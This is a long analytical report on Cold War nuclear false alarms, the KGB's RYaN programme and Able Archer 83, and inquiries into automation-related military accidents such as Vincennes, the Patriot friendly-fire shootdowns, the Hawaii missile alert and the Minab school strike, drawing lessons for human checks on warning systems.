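On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a rocket from Andøya, an island in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The rocket was bigger than those that usually flew from the island, and on Russian radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and activated his nuclear briefcase. By most accounts the crews could see within several minutes that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

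The equipment worked properly in this case. The radar detected a real rocket, and the crews reported it. Part of the Russian government knew about the launch, but because of a paperwork error the information did not reach the part that needed it.

A lone missile from the Norwegian Sea could look like the start of an attack, although Petrov's rule that nobody starts a war with so few missiles would have been a reason for calm. American and Soviet planners both worried about an attack that began with a single nuclear explosion high above the ground. Marsh described how the electromagnetic pulse from such an explosion could interrupt communications as early as seven minutes after a submarine launch.

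Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. Many retellings add that he came within minutes of ordering a strike, which is much harder to support. Russia has published no log of the alert, and Yeltsin, who was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya, had reason to show that he was in command. An active briefcase connects the president to his commanders but doesn't send an order. If the procedure Podvig describes for 1983 still applied, Russia would also have waited for explosions on its territory before striking, though it is unclear whether an explosion far above its territory would have counted.

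The alarm was serious all the same. By Yeltsin's account it reached a head of state, which neither of the American alarms did.

### What exposed each error, and how close it came

| Alarm | Source of the false warning | First reason for doubt | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Test data on a live computer | Satellites and radars showed nothing | A conference, in under six minutes |
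| June 1980 | A faulty chip | Sensors showed nothing, and each post had different numbers | NORAD's assessment, though the alert of 3 June lasted about half an hour |
| September 1983 | Sunlight on clouds | Only five missiles, from a satellite system the officer distrusted | Petrov's report, with radar staying quiet |
| January 1995 | A real rocket and a lost notice | The rocket's path | The rocket flew away from Russia |

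In the American cases, commanders recognised the false warnings mainly by checking a second source of data. They could compare NORAD's processed picture with data taken directly from the satellites and radars. Petrov had no second source in time, so he relied on his own reasoning. In 1995 a second sensor would not have helped, because it would have detected the same rocket.

The effect of the political climate is harder to assess. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* credits low tension with making officers sceptical from the start in 1979. But relations were considerably worse by June 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Brown reported that officers recognised the data as false in two or three minutes. Petrov also correctly judged his alarm to be false in one of the tensest years of the Cold War, so a calm climate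 was not necessary for officers to recognise a false alarm. However, none of the four alarms came during an open confrontation, so they can't show what the same officers would have done in October 1962.

Official judgements of the American alarms seem to conflict because they concern different dangers. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country was "in no way" close to unleashing nuclear war. The president had not been asked for a decision, and several steps remained before a launch. GAO, however, thought that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", and its head, Bowsher (1985), said in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Bombers had started their engines and command planes had taken off, and Soviet intelligence might have noticed. When reporters asked whether Soviet duty officers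 could react to such an alert and set off a chain reaction, a Pentagon official could only say that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, pointed out that a false alarm could coincide with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, and that officials might then launch the bombers or do something worse. The Soviet exercise of March 1980 came less than three months before the chip failed. If both had happened on the same night, the satellites would have detected real missile launches during the false alarm.

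### Repairs and their side effects

After November 1979 NORAD banned connecting the test computer to the main system without notifying everyone first. Brown told Carter that this had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), test data went out as real twice in March 1980, with a NORAD general monitoring each test. On 5 March a new radar not yet in service treated a simulated target as real. On 6 March someone at a ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. One memo attributes this to an error by the operator there, while another attributes it to a wrong instruction from an operator at Buckley, in the United States.

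No forces reacted on either day. The ban had not stopped the error, but the people watching had 72 hours' notice of the 6 March test, so they knew what they were seeing and the error did no harm. GAO reported that the Air Force then built a separate test centre for $16 million, as NORAD had requested before the first accident.

The chip failure led to more changes. NORAD got a screen that showed what it was sending to the other command centres, and its commander now had to release every outgoing warning. The line-check message no longer looked like an attack warning. SAC's duty officer, who used to alert the bombers on any indication, now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data under most conditions. This comparison would have kept the bombers' engines off on 3 June. It would also take time in a real attack, and Marsh put the flight time of a submarine-launched missile at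 9 to 12 minutes.

NORAD temporarily switched to its backup computer, which sent every post the same information. Different numbers on different screens had been one of the clues that the June alarms were false, so a fault in the backup might have been harder to spot. The switch also left NORAD without some of the displays it used to assess an attack in detail.

In 1985 Bowsher told Congress that the computers at NORAD and the other three posts still processed data differently, so officers could reach different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had known this since 1980 and had removed about half of the differences. He said that NORAD had dealt with the faults behind the alarms of 1979 and 1980, but that false events had continued.

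## The Soviet search for signs of a first strike, 1981–1984

Satellites and radars can detect a missile only after launch. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union also tried to recognise an American attack days or weeks beforehand, from signs of NATO preparations. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, called this programme RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". KGB officers abroad collected the signs, and the agency wanted to use computers to help interpret them. RYaN is the closest historical precedent for computer advice on an enemy's nuclear intentions.

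The fullest American account is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret study for the White House that the government released in 2015 with many passages blacked out. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles used East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records to argue that much of the American account is wrong. The two accounts agree that RYaN existed but disagree about how much of it worked in 1983 and whether it frightened anyone who could order an attack.

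### Why the KGB went looking

Senior Soviet commanders, who had lived through the German surprise attack of 1941, expected a new American missile, the Pershing II, to arrive in West Germany at the end of 1983. According to the Advisory Board, they calculated that it would cut their warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. Warsaw Pact sources gave the missile a range of 2,500 kilometres. Its actual range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned bases.

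In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and might strike first, and he made warning of an attack their top priority. But two months later he told Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, East Germany's security service, that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war". Miles found this conversation in the Stasi files. Andropov may have been hedging, or he may have exaggerated the danger to make his officers work harder. Officers who had heard only the first statement had to treat the threat as real.

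### What the stations had to report

In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its London station and others in NATO countries a standing order to look for preparations for a nuclear attack. Headquarters estimated that seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision and the strike, so the stations would have about a week to detect the preparations.

The list of signs grew long. The Wilson Center Digital Archive has published a KGB catalogue of them from November 1984, and Miles found that the final version, settled only in 1986, had 292. Some were sensible, such as troops receiving protective suits or crews servicing long-range missiles more often. Others had many innocent explanations:

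- unusually full car parks at government buildings
- officials leaving a dinner or a ball abruptly and all at once
- blood donation drives
- museums closing to move their collections
- farmers slaughtering livestock in large numbers
- gold, jewellery and rare paintings changing hands.

With a list this long, at least one sign will nearly always appear. Suppose that in any fortnight each of the 292 signs has a 2 per cent chance of appearing for an innocent reason, independently of the others. The chance that none appears is 0.98²⁹², or about 0.3 per cent, and on average about six will appear. The 2 per cent is invented, but the point holds for much lower figures. An analyst can't judge whether a few signs point to an attack without knowing how many appear in an ordinary fortnight.

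The KGB required stations to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing. This rule might have helped, because a run of empty reports would have shown headquarters what was normal. But the London station often missed the deadline, and headquarters praised it for the signs it did find. In March 1984, headquarters singled out a report on a local campaign for blood donors as especially interesting.

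The London officers who worked on RYaN did not believe an attack was coming. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken, and thought the station's own alarmist reports might be partly to blame. They kept reporting because headquarters had asked for signs of an attack, not for their opinion of them. That same March, the station took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". KGB reports usually left out their specific sources, so a reader in Moscow could not easily tell that this one came from a newspaper.

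### A score out of 100

The computer model described by the Advisory Board instead measured Soviet strength relative to that of the United States. The KGB developed it in the 1970s and put it into use in 1979, after telling the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance of power without such a model. The model held 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, reportedly chosen from factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the Politburo reportedly received results once a month.

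The model fixed American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it.

| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | Below this, the KGB and the military would tell the leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

The score did not directly measure what the United States intended. KGB analysts assumed that a country with decisive superiority might attack, so they treated a measure of strength as a warning. In a hypothetical model where military and economic power each count for half, a country that scores 70 on the first and 30 on the second gets 50 overall. If its economic score then falls to 20, its overall score falls to 45. A bad harvest or a failed five-year plan would therefore raise the model's estimate of the danger, even if nothing had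 changed in Washington. Nobody could check the thresholds against experience either, because there had never been an American first strike.

The Advisory Board suspected that the model's claim to be scientific appealed to the top Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers. But the Board could not tell how far the score influenced the Politburo, and it found no evidence that anyone had tied the score to a war plan. One partly censored passage mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. The missing words might give the source of this claim or cast doubt on it, so the passage can't establish that this was Soviet policy.

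The Advisory Board is also the only source for the figures on the model's size and thresholds, and censors have removed the sources it used. Miles reports no Eastern file that confirms them. The files he uses describe RYaN in 1983 as a research project at a KGB institute. A month before the NATO exercise that supposedly set off the scare, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records that KGB experts were still explaining their new early-detection system to their East German colleagues in August 1984. Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, later called RYaN a burdensome waste of time.

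The two accounts may concern different parts of the programme. The KGB could have been running a model of the balance of power while it was still designing a computer system to process the signs. That would explain why American sources describe monthly results and the Stasi files describe unfinished research, but no published document settles the question.

### How fear could feed itself

The Advisory Board believed that RYaN had become a "self-reinforcing cycle". Leaders who feared an attack told the KGB to look for signs of one. Headquarters wrote a list of questions based on that fear, and the stations sent whatever matched the list. Moscow praised these reports, asked for more and encouraged the stations by sending them its own alarming assessments. The next reports therefore looked like independent confirmation of a fear that headquarters had spread. Scraps from newspapers went into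 the RYaN database, and a leader who saw only the conclusion would not have known how weak the evidence was.

Allison's model would predict this filtering of evidence, which can happen even when everyone involved acts rationally. The officers were answering the question they had been given. Software that combines intelligence today could filter evidence in the same way if its designers base its search criteria on a leader's worry.

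Published KGB orders confirm the questions put to its stations, but the stories about the London station's answers probably come largely from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who spied for Britain and defected in 1985. The stories are plausible, and some people inside the system had similar worries. Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog, describes Stasi notes that hint at concern about a lack of "clear-headedness" over RYaN, for which the KGB had received money to create 300 new posts. The evidence is weakest for the last step, the database's influence on the leaders' thinking. The best examples date from March 1984, so they can't show that the cycle was already under way in November 1983.

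### What was new in Able Archer 83

Every autumn NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in Able Archer, a command-post exercise in which headquarters mainly exchanged messages. In 1983 it ran from 7 to 11 November. Some accounts say it started on 2 November, but Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) disputes this, citing a US Air Force report. In the script, Soviet troops had invaded West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO responded with chemical weapons, then limited nuclear strikes, and finally an all-out attack.

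NATO had made that year's version more realistic. In earlier years the imaginary forces had started on general alert, but this time messages moved them there step by step from normal readiness. Staff tested new procedures for sending release orders. Commands moved from their permanent war headquarters to alternate ones, and 170 flights carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence, according to the National Security Archive. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

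Each change made the exercise better training but also made it look more like preparation for war. Soviet war plans assumed that an attack might begin under cover of an exercise. As a precaution, however, Miles writes that the National Security Council, the White House body for security policy, kept President Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise to show that it was only a rehearsal.

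### The Soviet alert and the officer who did not match it

Soviet forces reacted more strongly than in earlier years. The Advisory Board counted more than 36 intelligence flights. From 4 to 10 November the Soviet air force suspended all other flying, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and some forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. On 8 or 9 November Moscow asked KGB stations in Western Europe to report any increase in the alert level at American bases.

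Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, knew that Soviet air units had raised their readiness but recommended that American forces not raise theirs. A matching alert would have looked like a sensible precaution, but it would also have given the KGB the sign that Moscow had just asked it to look for.

The Advisory Board thought Perroots had acted correctly on instinct. Nobody had told him that Soviet leaders might fear an attack, and the extent of the Soviet alert became known only two weeks after the exercise. He later pressed for an investigation, which led to the board's study. In a memo described in the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021), he wrote that the alert of one Soviet air army had "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". In its response, the CIA accepted that raising the American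 alert level could have had serious consequences.

Analysts in Washington were much less worried. In December 1983 the CIA judged that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war, according to the National Security Archive. US intelligence concluded in two formal estimates in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, found it hard to believe that they could fear an American strike, because he knew the idea was preposterous. He was judging their fears by what he knew of American plans, which they could not see.

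The analysts had also made a technical mistake. When they had no information on a Soviet unit's readiness, they assumed it had not changed, and then treated the small number of alerted units as a sign of calm.

The Advisory Board objected most to the estimates' certainty. It wanted analysts to give each explanation a probability and to weigh the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose they had seen only a 10 per cent chance that the Soviet fear was real, but thought that ignoring a real fear would do 50 times as much harm as taking a false one seriously. The expected harm would have been 5 (0.1 × 50) for ignoring the fear and 0.9 (0.9 × 1) for taking it seriously. Taking it seriously would therefore have been the better policy, even though the fear was probably not real.

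### Did Soviet leaders expect an attack?

The case for real danger relies on American intelligence about the alert, on Gordievsky and on the Advisory Board's study. The National Security Archive called the study the strongest evidence to date when it published the text in 2015. The study, which is more careful than many retellings, says that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" that the exercise hid an attack, and that the depth of their concern is hard to gauge. Gordievsky remembered a telegram of 8 or 9 November that reported an alert at American bases, but no copy has turned up in the archives.

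Miles relies on Warsaw Pact records and recollections. The Czechoslovak military report on Able Archer is little more than a page long. According to an East German report, the nuclear scenario served the aims of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's view of the world situation. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparation for war. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting in September after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, but its next two meetings after Able Archer, on 15 and 24 November, dealt mainly with domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a Politburo member, said that the exercise had never come to the Politburo's attention. Several generals and diplomats also denied that anyone had expected an attack.

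This evidence has weaknesses too. East German and Czechoslovak officers did not necessarily know what the Soviet General Staff was thinking, and retired Soviet generals had reason to deny that a NATO exercise had scared them. Miles argues that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise script turned nuclear, which would make no sense if commanders had feared a hidden strike. According to the Advisory Board, the flying ban lasted until the 10th and the alert ended by the 11th. If those dates are right, Miles's argument fails. Miles also notes that the alert coincided with the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution on 7 November, when some missile crews heard that an attack was more likely because of the holiday. The anniversary could explain some of the precautions, but less easily all of them.

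Miles is more convincing about the leadership. No document shows the Politburo discussing an attack during Able Archer, let alone planning to strike first. A computer project that its own developers considered unfinished was also unlikely to persuade the Politburo that an attack was coming. The case for danger is stronger at lower levels, where air force units handled nuclear weapons in response to an exercise. Several more things would have had to go wrong there to start a war, but an American counter-alert might have been the first.

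The records that could settle the matter are mostly closed. The KGB's archives have never been generally open to scholars, and the sources behind the American study's most important claims remain blacked out. A British intelligence assessment is still secret, although Gordon Barrass, who served on the committee that produced it, says it was less alarming than the American one. In November 2025 the National Security Archive reported that the State Department had quietly deleted war-scare records from its published official history. The Archive posted copies online.

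## Official inquiries into procedural and automation failures

Historians studying the nuclear alarms have partial logs and, on the Soviet side, mostly memories. Accidents with conventional weapons are easier to study because investigators can question the crew within days and compare their answers with the computer records. But inquiries are held after disasters, not when a crew corrects a machine's error, so these cases can show how errors happen but not how often.

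### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with Iran's air force. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and the US Department of Defense published its report as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded the plane's altitude and many of the operators' button presses.

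The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many targets at once. Aegis measured course, speed and altitude but could not tell one type of aircraft from another, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised that it could. The crew supplied the identification. One operator entered the plane as "unknown, assumed enemy" when it crossed the coast, and another later labelled it an F-14, a fighter that Iran had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. The inquiry doesn't support some writers' claim that Aegis identified the airliner correctly and the crew overrode it.

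The mistaken F-14 label came from the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, in which aircraft answer a radio query with a code. Flight 655 sent a code in the mode that airliners use, but an operator also saw a military code that the ship associated with Iranian F-14s. He had aimed his query at the plane as it left Bandar Abbas and had not since moved the range setting, which did not follow the target automatically. Fogarty concluded that the military code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The equipment had probably read another aircraft's signal correctly.

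| Minutes after take-off | Altitude on the tapes | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,160 feet | An operator reported a possible F-14, and another put that label on a large screen |
| 4 | 7,000 feet | An officer called out that it might be an airliner, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement |
| 5 | 10,000 feet | The captain had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles, but he waited |
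| 6 | 11,000 to 12,000 feet | An operator began to report that the plane was descending |
| 7 | 12,950 feet | The first missile left the ship |

The large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers, did not show the plane's altitude. It appeared on small read-outs at the consoles, which he left to better-trained operators. The reports he heard were correct until the plane was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the sailor who coordinated tactical information began calling out a falling altitude, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. The captain's air warfare adviser passed this on without looking at his own read-out, which showed the plane climbing. The adviser testified that he had "reacted to people" he knew and considered reliable.

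Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the coordinator was sure an F-14 was attacking and unconsciously made the data fit. Fogarty also thought that he might have confused altitude with range, which really was falling. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, discusses a third possibility. Aegis may have changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to an American plane approaching a carrier to land, so anyone who looked up the old number would have seen the wrong plane. The tapes show one operator looking up the old number for five seconds, but the plane he found was at 11,900 feet, higher than the airliner was then, so that look alone could not have suggested a descent.

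*Machine Failing* blames information overload and poor displays more than the crew's expectations. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, argued for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He didn't get it, so operators had to compare altitude readings in their heads during combat. The missing indicator made mistakes easy, but on its own it should have produced random errors, and four people erred in the same direction. Either expecting an attack or mistaking range for altitude would explain the bias, and the four may also have influenced each other.

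Some of the crew remembered accurate details but got the timing wrong. A supervisor remembered seeing the plane at 7,800 feet, but according to the tapes it passed that height as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that the error also reached Washington, where Crowe first announced that the plane had been diving.

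Officers disagreed over how much the false reports mattered. Crowe noted that the first one came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, and that a plane at 13,000 feet could still attack. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer.

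The written rules let a captain fire at an aircraft that showed hostile intent without waiting for it to shoot, and Rogers's superior told him to warn it first. Rogers's crew sent repeated warnings, but the wording did not make clear which aircraft they meant. Fogarty found that Rogers had applied the rules correctly and recommended no punishment for anyone. Rogers himself had made the one change that weakened the checks, by moving his best air warfare officer to the seat beside him and leaving a less experienced officer in the post responsible for verifying the reports.

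The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, were watching the same plane. Some of them took it for an airliner, and their captain judged it no threat. His decision was easier because the plane was not heading for his ship and he was not in a gunfight.

### Two aircraft that Patriot took for missiles

Patriot, an American air defence system, has an automatic mode in which it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main task was to intercept ballistic missiles, but it also shot down two friendly aircraft.

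The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. Its descent matched the profile of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the profile was too broad because it covered missiles from around the world, not only the types Iraq had. The crew queried the aircraft's IFF, as the procedure required, and got no answer. The Tornado's IFF had most likely lost power without a cockpit warning. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.

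The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and they fired in self-defence. An American inquiry found that they had followed the rules and not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that they had obeyed the rules but considered the rules too weak. It also thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its course changed.

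The procedure treated a silent transponder as a sign of an enemy aircraft. Silence is weak evidence if friendly aircraft often fail to answer, and the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, pointed out that the coalition's encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system had already performed badly in many exercises.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders kept their launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before a missile was fired. On 2 April this precaution contributed to the next accident. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that interference between radars had produced a false missile track. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker found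 a nearby American F/A-18 instead, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the military's official summary, which differs on an important point in saying that the command centre ordered the launch. Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and later assessed the accidents for the Army, explains how an order to get ready could have led to a launch. The official summary also explains why everyone was so sure. Two batteries and the command centre all reported a missile, and each report made the others "increasingly confident". But according to *Machine Failing*, false missile tracks like these appear when Patriot radars work close together and follow the same aircraft. The second battery's report was therefore not independent confirmation, and two Patriot radars would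 not have satisfied the two-sensor rule.

Patriot's error rate looks tiny or alarming depending on what the errors are measured against. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so two wrongful shootdowns come to about one in 20,000. But Patriot engaged only nine real missiles, so two of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example of a good sensor whose alarms were mostly false.

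### Trust in which reading?

The Vincennes and Patriot cases don't support a general rule that crews should trust automated systems more, or that they should trust them less. The Vincennes crew should have relied more on their read-outs, which correctly showed the plane climbing. The Patriot crews trusted a classification that was wrong.

On Vincennes, the altitude read-out was correct, but the IFF box gave the operator a code from another aircraft, and he believed it too readily. An order to "trust the system" would have been unsafe because it would have strengthened the crew's belief in the false F-14 label as well as in the true altitude.

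A Patriot crew that distrusted everything the system reported would have avoided both accidents but might have let a warhead through. All nine of the Iraqi missiles that Patriot engaged were real, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably so. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that crews facing a ballistic missile often have too little time to ask, and that it was luck that no more missiles came.

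A narrower and more useful lesson is that operators need to know what a reading measures, which object it belongs to and what could make it wrong. The adviser on Vincennes needed only to look down at his display. The Patriot crews had no comparable check, so they would have needed to know beforehand that radars close together could produce a false missile track, or that a friendly plane might not answer an identification signal.

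The Ministry of Defence found that training taught Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and gave them little practice at recognising false alarms. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' skill at keeping track of aircraft. Hawley had warned of such problems in an unpublished paper in 1992. He writes that the Army later taught crews to question Patriot's classifications, but that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

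Automation failures depend on the organisation as well as the technology. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's handling of Patriot with the Navy's handling of Aegis and concludes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways. The Navy's approach has not prevented all such accidents. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the incident to many problems, some of them systemic.

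### A drill in Hawaii and a maintenance check in India

In two other cases, there was no target for the machines to misidentify. On 13 January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency agency started an unannounced missile drill by telephone as the night shift handed over to the day shift. The recording began and ended with the word "exercise", repeated three times, but it also contained the words "this is not a drill", which violated procedure. At 8.07 a.m., an officer on the day shift selected the live alert and clicked "yes" when the software prompted him to confirm. Phones across the state received a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way.

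The officer said he had believed the attack was real, although his colleagues understood it was a drill. Investigators at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the alert system, could not at first tell whether he had mistaken the drill for a real attack or sent the alert by accident, according to Next TV's *FCC*. In either case, one person could send an alert alone. The confirmation question offered little protection, because someone who believes an attack is real will answer yes.

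Managers at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency realised within minutes that the alert was false, but the agency had no procedure for withdrawing it. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency January 13, 2018 False Alert* found that the agency took 13 minutes to post a correction on social media and 38 minutes to send one to phones. The FCC blamed human error and inadequate safeguards. Hawaii's own inquiry, quoted in NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*, also cited "insufficient management controls" and poor software design.

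On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan, which, like India, has nuclear weapons. The missile came down near Mian Channu, 124 kilometres from the border. Pakistan's military said that it was unarmed, and nobody died. India took two days to acknowledge the launch publicly, and at first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August the Indian Air Force announced that its court of inquiry had instead found that three officers departed from standard operating procedures. The government dismissed them.

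India has not published the inquiry, so outsiders don't know what the crew's equipment showed. Indian newspapers reported part of the story in 2024, when one of the officers challenged his dismissal. The air force told the court that the crew knew the missiles' combat connectors were still attached to a junction box and failed to stop the launcher's commander. The officer replied that he had been trained in maintenance, not operations. If he is right, the dismissals punished a departure from procedure without addressing the decision to assign him to an operational role.

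Pakistan did not retaliate, but it complained that India had not told it about the accident at once. As in Hawaii, the correction was slow. Pakistan's complaint was reasonable, because a prompt call would have been the simplest way to stop an accident from looking like an attack.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

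Walls had separated the school from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. Some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the targeting database. NDTV also cites a report that targeting staff used a seven-year-old image that did not show the school. These details are hard to reconcile, since an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch.

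The Pentagon has not released its investigation or officially disclosed what part AI played. The available account comes from unnamed officials, who told Bloomberg in September 2026 that some staff relied too heavily on AI in the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps plan strikes, and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that Palantir said it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that nothing published establishes that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

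Other failures in the officials' account can be explained without AI. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven cut some target preparation from hours to minutes. It also reports that the Pentagon had cut back the teams responsible for limiting civilian harm, and that nobody from those teams reviewed the site. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and the White House dismissed the UN council behind the mission.

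If the officials are right, Minab differs from both Vincennes and Patriot because the staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the target was sound, when the software may never have checked. They did not accept or reject a wrong answer from the machine. Palantir has since added a tool that looks for such inconsistencies, and a source told Bloomberg that it had already found some.

### What carries over to nuclear decisions

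The way information reached Rogers is a good parallel for a nuclear decision. He relied on an adviser who had not checked a number in front of him, and a president would rely on a spoken summary from the head of Strategic Command, with no read-out to check. Confusing a drill with the real thing is also a risk in nuclear forces, where test data were mistaken for real data in 1979 and a practice launch order was sent out as a real one.

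The pressure to fire is less similar in the nuclear case. Rogers had under four minutes after first hearing of the threat, and he thought he could lose his ship if he waited. A president may have little more time, but could wait and still retaliate from submarines. More people also check nuclear warnings, as they did in 1979 and 1980, while the battery that shot down the Tornado was almost alone. These checks are only partly reassuring, because in the F/A-18 case operators at several posts agreed on the same false missile.

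The IFF fault had appeared in Patriot exercises for years, and the Army still had not fixed it. Designers of nuclear warning software have less experience to draw on because there has been no real attack to learn from, so some faults may stay hidden until the first serious crisis.

An engineer told Hawley that the firing logic in Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thought near-complete automation suited Safeguard because operators would switch it on only in a nuclear war, when few friendly aircraft would be at risk and commanders would accept almost any error to stop a warhead. The Army then used similar logic in Patriot, which had to operate among many friendly aircraft. Early warning is more like Patriot's situation in Iraq than the war Safeguard was built for, because nearly everything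 the sensors detect is harmless and the officers on duty first have to establish whether a war has begun.

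## Wargames, simulations and surveys on choosing a nuclear strike

Once officers have judged a warning to be real, the president has to choose from strikes that other people planned in advance. Researchers can't watch a president do this, so they have put students, officials and members of the public in the president's place. Most people who play the president alone launch, and in some surveys half of Americans said they would use a nuclear weapon against a country that has none. But experienced officials who played wargames, in which teams act out a crisis, tended to hold back.

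### Fifteen minutes and three strikes

The political scientist Sharon Weiner and the disarmament researcher Moritz Kütt built a virtual reality game called The Nuclear Biscuit, after the nickname of the card that carries the president's launch codes. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, they ran their study between September and December 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington.

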